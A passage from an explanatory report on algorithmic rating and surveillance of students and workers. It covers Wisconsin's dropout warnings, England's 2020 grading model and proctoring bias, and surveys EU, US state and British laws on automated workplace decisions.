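Wisconsin's real scores also differed by race among pupils who were equally likely to graduate. Among pupils with an actual graduation rate of 80 per cent, White pupils had scores of around 35 and non-White pupils around 60. A school that helped pupils with the lowest scores first would therefore have reached the White pupils sooner.

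So the same system could be unfair to Black pupils in two opposite ways, by flagging too many who would graduate and by ranking others too low on the list for help. Which error matters more depends on whether a flag leads to tutoring or to low expectations.

Perdomo and colleagues tested the label's effect by comparing pupils within one percentage point of a cut-off. Pupils just above and just below it are almost identical, so any later difference probably comes from the label. Being labelled high instead of moderate risk raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6, so the label may have helped a good deal, done nothing or done slight harm. The result applies only to pupils near the cut-off.

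Schools may not have known what to do with the warnings. The state recommended attending to high-risk pupils first but, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), never prescribed how to act on a score or systematically recorded what help pupils received. Perdomo and colleagues report that a trial of another warning system, in 73 Midwestern schools, found a small fall in chronic absence after a year but no change in suspensions or in the share of pupils with low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites the same trial as evidence that such systems can also reduce course failure.

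*Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that dropout prediction reproduces injustice however accurate it is, because it continues a long history of stigmatising the "dropout". Perdomo and colleagues give this criticism some practical support. Information about schools and districts, such as size, budget and average income, identified pupils who needed help about as well as the individual scores did. Five schools accounted for a tenth of Wisconsin's dropouts, so the state could have sent tutors there without labelling any child.

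Maurice Newton and Mia Townsend, two Black pupils who wrote the article in The Markup, learned about DEWS only when a reporter contacted them. Townsend also describes a counsellor who declined to recommend her for advanced classes because her grades had fluctuated. She enrolled anyway and was enjoying them. People make discouraging predictions too, but Townsend could argue with her counsellor, whereas she didn't know that DEWS existed. The state removed the scores from school dashboards in October 2023 and said it was evaluating the system's future.

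### How England graded students without exams

England cancelled its 2020 exams because of COVID-19. Teachers instead estimated the grade each student would have achieved and ranked the students within each grade. Ofqual, the exam regulator, expected some schools to be more generous than others, so it used a statistical model to adjust the grades. The model raised the same questions about fairness, although it was not AI in the modern sense.

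For each subject at each school, the model first decided how many students should get each grade. In simplified form, the share who would reach a given grade or higher was

P = C + r(q − p),

where C is the share who had reached it at that school in previous years, q is the share expected from this year's students given their earlier exam results, p is the share that would have been expected from the previous years' students, and r is the proportion of this year's students whose earlier results were available. The school's students then received the grades in the order in which their teachers had ranked them.

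Suppose that a history class has 20 students and nobody at the school has recently earned an A*, the top grade. Based on their earlier exams, 3 per cent of this year's students would be expected to get an A*, compared with 2 per cent of previous students. If r is 1, P is 0 + (3 − 2), or 1 per cent. That is a fifth of a student, so nobody gets an A*. The student ranked first may be the best historian in the country, but the model uses only her rank in the class, so the school's past results limit the grade she can get.

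Ofqual (2020) knew about this problem and estimated that it affected about 0.2 per cent of grades. It said it could not tell in advance which grades to change, and relied on appeals to find them. Looking for large gaps between the teacher's grade and the model's would not have found them. *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (Noden, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) shows that 36 per cent of the A* grades teachers submitted became As, so an exceptional student who had wrongly lost one grade looked the same as thousands whose teachers had been optimistic.

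Classes with fewer than five students kept their teachers' grades, because the statistics were too weak, and classes of five to 15 got a mixture of teachers' grades and statistical grades. This favoured private schools, which have more small classes. The proportion of their grades that were A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with 2 points at comprehensives (ordinary state schools), according to Channel 4's *Did England exam system favour private schools* (2020).

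Students received the results on 13 August. The model had lowered 39 per cent of the grades and raised about 2 per cent. One student in ten had lost three or more grades in total. Four days later Ofqual withdrew the results and gave every student the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's.

### Whether the teachers' grades were fairer

The teachers' grades had been too high overall. According to *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, Ofqual's report on the model, the teachers' grades would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent in one year. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how students would do on a good day.

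Teachers could produce this inflation without favouring anyone. Suppose each student in a class of 20 has a 70 per cent chance of a B and a 30 per cent chance of a C. A B is the best single guess for every student, but about six of them would probably get a C in an exam.

The change also did not remove the private schools' advantage. Schools Week's *Private schools got biggest top A-levels boost after grade U-turn* (2020) reports that, after the change, the share of top grades was 16.6 percentage points higher than in 2019 at private schools and 12.7 points higher at state schools. State schools had the larger proportional increase because their share rose from 23 per cent, compared with 44.3 per cent at private schools.

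Girls also overtook boys in the share of A and A* grades, according to the official statistics in *16 to 19 performance*. Teachers may have favoured girls, or exams may understate what girls can do. The grades alone don't show which explanation is right, just as a gap in managers' ratings alone doesn't show whether the managers were biased.

Noden and colleagues found no sign that the model had systematically lowered poorer students' grades, relative to their teachers' grades, more than other students', once they accounted for schools and subjects. The widespread belief that the model had particularly disadvantaged poor students was largely mistaken by that measure. Asian students and girls were only slightly more likely to lose three or more grades. But past results already reflect unequal schooling, and a model that only keeps the gaps from widening preserves its effects.

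Roger Taylor, who chaired Ofqual, concluded that a better algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable. Students objected to losing a university place because of other people's results, without the chance to sit an exam. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also abandoned similar models. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, the regulators checked average results thoroughly but had people review few individual ones before results day, and the complaints about large gaps between teachers' grades and calculated grades were predictable.

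### Watching students

Schools have always taken attendance, with a good reason that few employers share: an unexplained absence may mean that a child is in danger. Problems arise when absence is also used to assess the pupil. DEWS put anyone who had missed more than 20 days "for any reason" in its highest tier of attendance risk, so a child in hospital got the same rating as one who was skipping school. Both may need help to catch up, but only the child skipping school needs a conversation about attendance.

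Colleges have gone further. *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction* (2024) describes systems that predict who will fail from e-book logs and connections to the campus Wi-Fi. A student who reads a printed copy or leaves her phone at home looks disengaged to these systems. One model that used coursework and online activity predicted final grades with about 94 per cent accuracy by the sixth week. But if 90 per cent of students pass a course, predicting that everyone will pass is already 90 per cent accurate. The study suggests that a subset of the data that is easier to collect could predict nearly as well, in which case a college has little reason to track students' phones.

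Exam-monitoring software is more intrusive. It typically records a student through her webcam and microphone, often in her bedroom, and flags events such as a missing face, a second voice or a glance away from the screen. Colleges use it because cheats can take grades and places from honest students. The software also lets people who are ill or live far away sit an exam at home.

*Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes et al., 2022) found that one proctoring program flagged students with darker skin more often, and women with the darkest skin most of all. A likely cause is that face detection works less well on darker skin. The software may also treat disabled students' ordinary behaviour as suspicious. A student with a tic may keep moving out of view, and one who reads questions aloud to understand them may appear to be talking to somebody.

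Even software without these faults would flag mostly honest people if cheating were rare. If 20 of 1,000 students cheat, and the software flags 16 of them and 5 per cent of everyone else, it flags 65 students, 49 of whom did nothing wrong. If the camera loses track of darker faces twice as often, an honest student with dark skin has a 10 per cent chance of being flagged. A lecturer who watches the recording can clear her, but she may already have spent the exam worrying about keeping her head still.

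### What employers can learn from schools

Wisconsin's data suggest a way to test whether a warning helps the person who gets it. The Domino's store that writes up drivers who score below 85 could compare those just under 85 with those just over it. The two groups drive almost equally well, so if the write-ups work, the drivers who were written up should improve more. A single store has too few drivers for this comparison, but a national chain may have enough.

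An employer could also check whether low scores are concentrated in a few branches, as dropouts were in a few schools. If they are, replacing a broken scanner or a bad manager might do more good than warning everyone who works there.

England's model most resembles the workplace practice of fixing how many people in each department can get each rating. If a weak sales team had no "outstanding" ratings last year and the employer allows it none this year, an excellent new hire is in the same position as the history student. But the employer has less excuse than Ofqual, which had no exam papers to look at, because it has a year of her sales.

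## What the law allows and requires

Laws mostly restrict what employers and schools may record, give people some right to an explanation or a human decision, and forbid discrimination. They rarely require that a rating measure someone's work well. Europeans have the broadest formal rights, though some important ones won't apply until December 2027. Most American workers depend on discrimination and leave laws, plus any protections their state adds.

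### Limits on what employers and schools record

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. Workers' consent rarely counts as one, so employers usually rely on "legitimate interests", which means they need the data for a real purpose and the harm to workers' rights doesn't outweigh that purpose. They must also collect and keep no more data than the purpose requires, a rule called data minimisation.

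The French regulator, the CNIL, applied both rules when it fined Amazon €32 million in 2023. It held that three scanner indicators had no legal basis. One, the Stow Machine Gun, flagged very fast scanning, and the other two recorded gaps of one to ten minutes and of ten minutes or more. The CNIL accepted that Amazon needed precise tracking for quality and safety, but found that supervisors had plenty of other real-time data and that workers might have to justify even very short interruptions. It also objected that Amazon kept every detailed indicator for 31 days, when weekly figures for each person would have been enough for appraisals and training.

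Amazon appealed and won on the indicators. On 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that they served the company's legitimate interests without excessive harm to workers' privacy or conditions, according to ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026). PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports that the court found that the Stow Machine Gun served to detect errors and did not set a working speed, and that the idle-time indicator ignored pauses of under ten minutes. The court said the indicator for shorter gaps covered only the time just before and after scheduled breaks, far less than the constant monitoring the CNIL had described.

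The court cut the fine to €15 million but agreed with the CNIL about the 31 days, because Amazon couldn't show why it needed each indicator for that long. French employers can therefore log a ten-minute gap but need a good reason to keep the log for a month. This gives some protection to someone like the warehouse worker whose morning gaps might reveal a pregnancy. If the company deletes the details after a few days, her supervisor can still ask about today's gap but won't find a six-week pattern.

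Hamburg's data protection commissioner imposed a larger fine, of €35.3 million, on the clothing company H&M in October 2020. Managers at its service centre in Nuremberg held "welcome back" talks with staff after holidays and sick leave, and recorded symptoms and diagnoses. They also recorded family problems and religious beliefs they heard about in casual conversation. Up to 50 managers could read some of these notes, and the company used them alongside performance evaluations to make decisions about people's jobs. The practice became known in 2019, when an error made the files visible across the company for several hours. H&M's managers collected this information by talking to staff and typing notes, so an employer can seriously break the law without using AI or sensors.

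American law has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but the Constitution limits searches by public bodies. In August 2022 a federal court in Ohio ruled that Cleveland State University, a public university, had violated a student's rights by having him scan his bedroom with a webcam before an online exam. That ruling doesn't bind private colleges or employers.

### Explanation and a human decision

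Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them, as dismissal clearly does. An employer can still automate such a decision if a contract makes that necessary, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their own account, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

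An employer could try to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a manager click "approve", but courts have looked at what the human does. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had dismissed several drivers by automated decision, with little more than symbolic human involvement. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An employee could make the same argument about a performance score that managers almost always follow, although the court has not yet decided a case about appraisals.

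The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that this requires an intelligible explanation of how the system used the person's data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Houston's teachers had no comparable right when SAS refused to disclose its program.

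Students can use the GDPR too. The Court of Justice decided in 2017 that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data, so the candidate can ask for a copy. In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act lets students, or their parents, inspect school records and ask for corrections. A student can use the Act to correct a wrongly recorded grade, but not to argue that the work deserved a better one.

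The EU's AI Act will add duties that apply even when a person makes the final decision. It treats AI as high-risk if it is meant to decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, or monitor and evaluate their performance. In education, the category includes AI that evaluates learning, decides on admission or monitors tests for cheating. Developers will have to manage risks, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers will have to assign that oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using it. The Act also entitles people to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them.

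Tools that do only minor work, such as improving something a person has already finished, can be exempt from the high-risk category. A chatbot that corrects the grammar in a manager's review might qualify. But AI that profiles people never qualifies, and profiling includes assessing their performance at work, so a model that proposes an employee's rating would remain high-risk.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published an amendment that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment and education, as the National Law Review reports. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up the national bodies that would supervise compliance. This is a fair reason, since a developer would struggle to prove that it meets a standard that hasn't been written. But the postponement leaves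 workers to rely on the GDPR for 16 more months.

The amendment also changed two rules that affect how well employers can check their own systems. It allows them, in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias. An employer that doesn't know its workers' ethnicity can't compare ratings between ethnic groups, but the Act previously gave this permission only to developers of high-risk systems. But the amendment weakened employers' duty to make sure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, and they now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

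### The ban on inferring emotions

Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The 2026 amendment did not roll back any rule already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so this ban still applies.

Whether the EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work covers sentiment analysis depends on the type of data the software uses. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, meaning data about physical or behavioural characteristics such as a face or voice. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines apply that definition to the ban, so an employer can't use software that infers anger from an agent's tone of voice, but it can use software that infers anger from the words in a transcript. On this interpretation, the ban doesn't cover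 an LLM that scores calls from transcripts alone.

The ban also doesn't stop a call centre from analysing customers' voices, according to the guidelines. An employer could therefore measure how angry the customers sound and mark down the agents who speak to the angriest ones, as long as the software doesn't infer the agents' own emotions. The guidelines aren't binding, and the sentence in the Act that sets out the ban doesn't mention biometric data, so a court could decide that the ban covers text as well.

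The guidelines treat fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, so an alarm that wakes a drowsy driver is lawful. Under the same guidelines, schools can't use AI to infer pupils' interest from their faces. The Act doesn't treat detecting a smile as emotion recognition unless the software uses the smile to infer what the person feels, so software like the kind that counted the online English teacher's smiles could be classified either way.

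California has a similar ban that probably covers text. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes it as a ban on predicting emotions from biometric data, but the enacted wording, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), is not limited to such data. The law forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about" an individual's emotional state, and it counts any system that collects employees' communications as a surveillance tool. A program that labels an agent "irritated" from a transcript would seem to break this rule, but a checklist item on whether the agent apologised would not, because it concerns what the agent said. Whether a checklist can include empathy is less clear, and employers and workers are likely to disagree about it.

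### Discrimination law in the United States

In nearly every American state, an employer can dismiss someone without a good reason unless a contract or a specific law prevents it. An inaccurate rating is therefore not enough for a lawsuit. The worker usually has to show that the employer discriminated against them or penalised them for exercising a protected right.

Ortutay and Olson report that the 26 Meta employees who sued over their layoffs cited several of the main federal laws. One is the Family and Medical Leave Act, which gives eligible employees up to 12 weeks of unpaid leave a year. Federal regulations forbid employers to treat that leave as a negative factor in decisions such as promotion or discipline. If Nadia's 20 days away from her insurance job were protected leave, dismissing her because of the score based on quarterly totals would in effect count the leave against her.

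The regulations do, however, let an employer refuse a bonus tied to a goal, such as a number of products sold, to an employee who missed the goal because of leave, provided it treats people on equivalent kinds of leave the same way. Nadia's employer could therefore lawfully deny her a bonus for closing 1,800 cases if she fell short because of her leave.

The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for a disability unless this would cause undue hardship. It also restricts criteria that tend to screen out disabled people, unless the job requires those criteria. An employer that halves someone's workload as an accommodation but still rates them against the full target is therefore taking a legal risk. The Pregnant Workers Fairness Act requires similar accommodations for limitations related to pregnancy.

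Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, sex, religion and national origin. Under it, a worker can bring a disparate-impact claim without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in 1971, and Congress wrote the procedure into the law in 1991:

1. The worker identifies a practice, such as a scoring rule, and shows that it burdens a protected group disproportionately.
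2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. Even then, the worker wins by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less discriminatory effect.

The invented firm that ranked 1,000 women and 1,000 men by yearly output laid off 119 women and 81 men. Under a common rule of thumb from federal guidelines issued in 1978, a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the best-treated group's rate. If "selection" means keeping one's job, the rates are 88.1 per cent for women and 91.9 per cent for men. The women's rate is 96 per cent of the men's, so the layoff passes this test. But a layoff that ignored sex would produce a gap this large less than once in 100 times, and courts also accept that kind of evidence.

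The firm would then have to defend its use of yearly totals. It might argue that it needs people who produce a lot, but the women could propose ranking by output per day worked, which measures productivity just as well. In this example, the firm would then lay off 100 women and 100 men. The men who took leave couldn't use this argument, because the rule doesn't burden men as a group. They would have to rely on the Family and Medical Leave Act.

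A composite score can make the first step difficult, because a worker who sees only the total can't tell which measure caused the harm. But the 1991 law allows a court to treat the whole process as one practice if its parts can't be separated. Lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg Government advise employers to check for such effects themselves and to change or remove any feature or weight that causes them.

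The federal government has largely stopped helping with these claims. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give them low priority, arguing that they undermine meritocracy and encourage people to see any imbalance in a workforce as discrimination. According to Ortutay and Olson, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has since dropped cases it was pursuing for some workers. The order didn't repeal the law, so workers can still sue on their own, and several states have their own bans on disparate impact. But workers have lost the help of an agency that could investigate and pay for lawyers. Title VII also allows only remedies such as lost pay and reinstatement in these cases, not compensation for distress or punitive damages, so lawyers who work for a share of the award may be less willing to take them.

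### California, Colorado and Illinois

Three states have gone further than federal law. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Law | Applies from | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 3773 | 1 January 2026 | No discriminatory effects from AI, and notice of its use |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | Explanation, correction and human review |
| California's privacy regulations | 1 January 2027 | Notice, access and sometimes an opt-out |
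| California AB 1883 | 1 January 2027 | No AI inference of emotions |
| California SB 947 | 1 July 2027 | No dismissal or discipline by AI alone |

Illinois amended its Human Rights Act in 2024. According to Workforce Bulletin's *Illinois Proposed Notice Rules for Complying with Workplace AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026), the amendment covers AI that has the effect of discriminating in promotion, discipline, discharge and other terms of employment. Illinois workers can thus challenge a biased score under state law whatever the EEOC does. The state proposed detailed notice rules under the law in May 2026 and took comments until 29 June.

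Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. The new law covers technology that "materially influences" important decisions about people. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, an organisation has 30 days after an unfavourable decision to explain the technology's role in plain language. The person can also have factual errors in their data corrected and ask for a meaningful human review. These rights would have helped Stephen Normandin, the Amazon driver whose appeal depended on a broken parcel locker, if they covered his contract.

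The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* has important exceptions. It doesn't cover spreadsheets that need human analysis and contain no machine learning, or tools that a person uses solely to summarise or draft information for human review. But a spreadsheet can penalise people for taking leave just as an AI system can. A company could also describe an LLM that writes appraisals as a drafting tool, though the exception shouldn't apply if the model proposes the rating.

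California's first attempt to restrict automated dismissal failed in October 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act". The bill would have required human input in decisions to discipline or fire workers, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act* reports that Newsom objected mainly to the bill's notice requirements, which would have made employers disclose almost any automated tool, even "the most innocuous" software for scheduling or workflow.

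Newsom signed a narrower successor, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person has to corroborate the result, and the employer can't use a result that this reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee gets a written notice at the time of the decision and can ask for a description of the data the system used about them. In a legal dispute, once it is clear that the employer used such a system, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

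The law lets the reviewer corroborate a score with the same data that produced it, so a supervisor who checked a missed greeting only against the faulty transcript would meet the requirement. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier, stricter draft required an independent investigation even if the system had only assisted the decision, and it barred employers from using customer ratings as their main evidence. The final text also doesn't regulate pay or promotion, so an employer can still use a score to deny someone a raise without any human review.

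California's civil-rights regulations on automated systems took effect in October 2025 and impose duties to avoid discrimination, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). The state's privacy regulations on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's law. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that many systems may fall outside the privacy regulations because these apply only to certain businesses. They also cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement.

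### Britain's general laws

Pannini and Benassi note that Britain has no law specifically on AI and leaves existing regulators to apply general principles. Workers there still have several protections, but they have to base their complaints on laws that Parliament wrote for other purposes.

British data protection law largely follows the GDPR. In February 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 staff at 38 leisure centres, because less intrusive methods such as cards were available. However, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it easier for organisations to take fully automated decisions that don't use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must still tell people about a significant decision and let them contest it or ask for a person to intervene.

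Britain's Equality Act 2010 prohibits indirect discrimination, which closely resembles disparate impact in US law. It also protects disabled workers from unfavourable treatment because of something resulting from their disability, such as slower typing or extra absence, unless the employer can justify it. Employees can claim unfair dismissal after two years' service, a period that falls to six months in January 2027. An employer that fires a qualifying employee over a call score would have to show a fair reason and a reasonable procedure, a requirement most American employers don't face.

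### What employers and unions want changed

Employers object most to the cost and breadth of these rules. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) argues that the law regulates low-risk uses. The law does define an automated system broadly enough to include a score from ordinary statistical modelling, but that breadth matters less than it would have under the vetoed bill, because the main duties now begin only when a score leads to discipline or dismissal.

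The complaint about time is stronger. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that Colorado's final rules will appear only shortly before companies have to follow them. The state has published no estimate of the costs. Its attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but that promise isn't binding. Crenshaw asks that companies get at least 12 months after the final rules to comply, and a chance to correct mistakes before they face a penalty. A small firm that buys its software from a vendor could reasonably need that time. Privacy and consumer groups, including EPIC, have asked Colorado for stronger rules instead.

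Liz Shuler, president of the American union federation AFL-CIO, called California's laws "an essential step forward" but said workers were still a long way from having a say in how employers introduce AI, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026). Under SB 947, a worker learns about the system's role only when the employer announces the punishment. According to Mondaq, an earlier version would have let workers and their unions sue. The final text instead assigns enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

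The civil penalty is $500 per violation. Suppose a proper review of a dismissal takes a manager four hours at $60 an hour, or $240. If the penalty were the only risk, an employer would save money by skipping reviews unless it expected to be caught about half the time. The law also allows punitive damages and legal fees, which make skipping reviews much riskier, but only if an official brings a case.

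Pannini and Benassi found that British call centres often consulted worker representatives only after deciding to adopt AI. German works councils, which employees elect, have a stronger right. An employer can't introduce any technical system that can monitor behaviour or performance until the council agrees or an arbitration panel decides. Before the system scores anyone, the council can therefore negotiate which measures count, who sees them and how the system treats leave.
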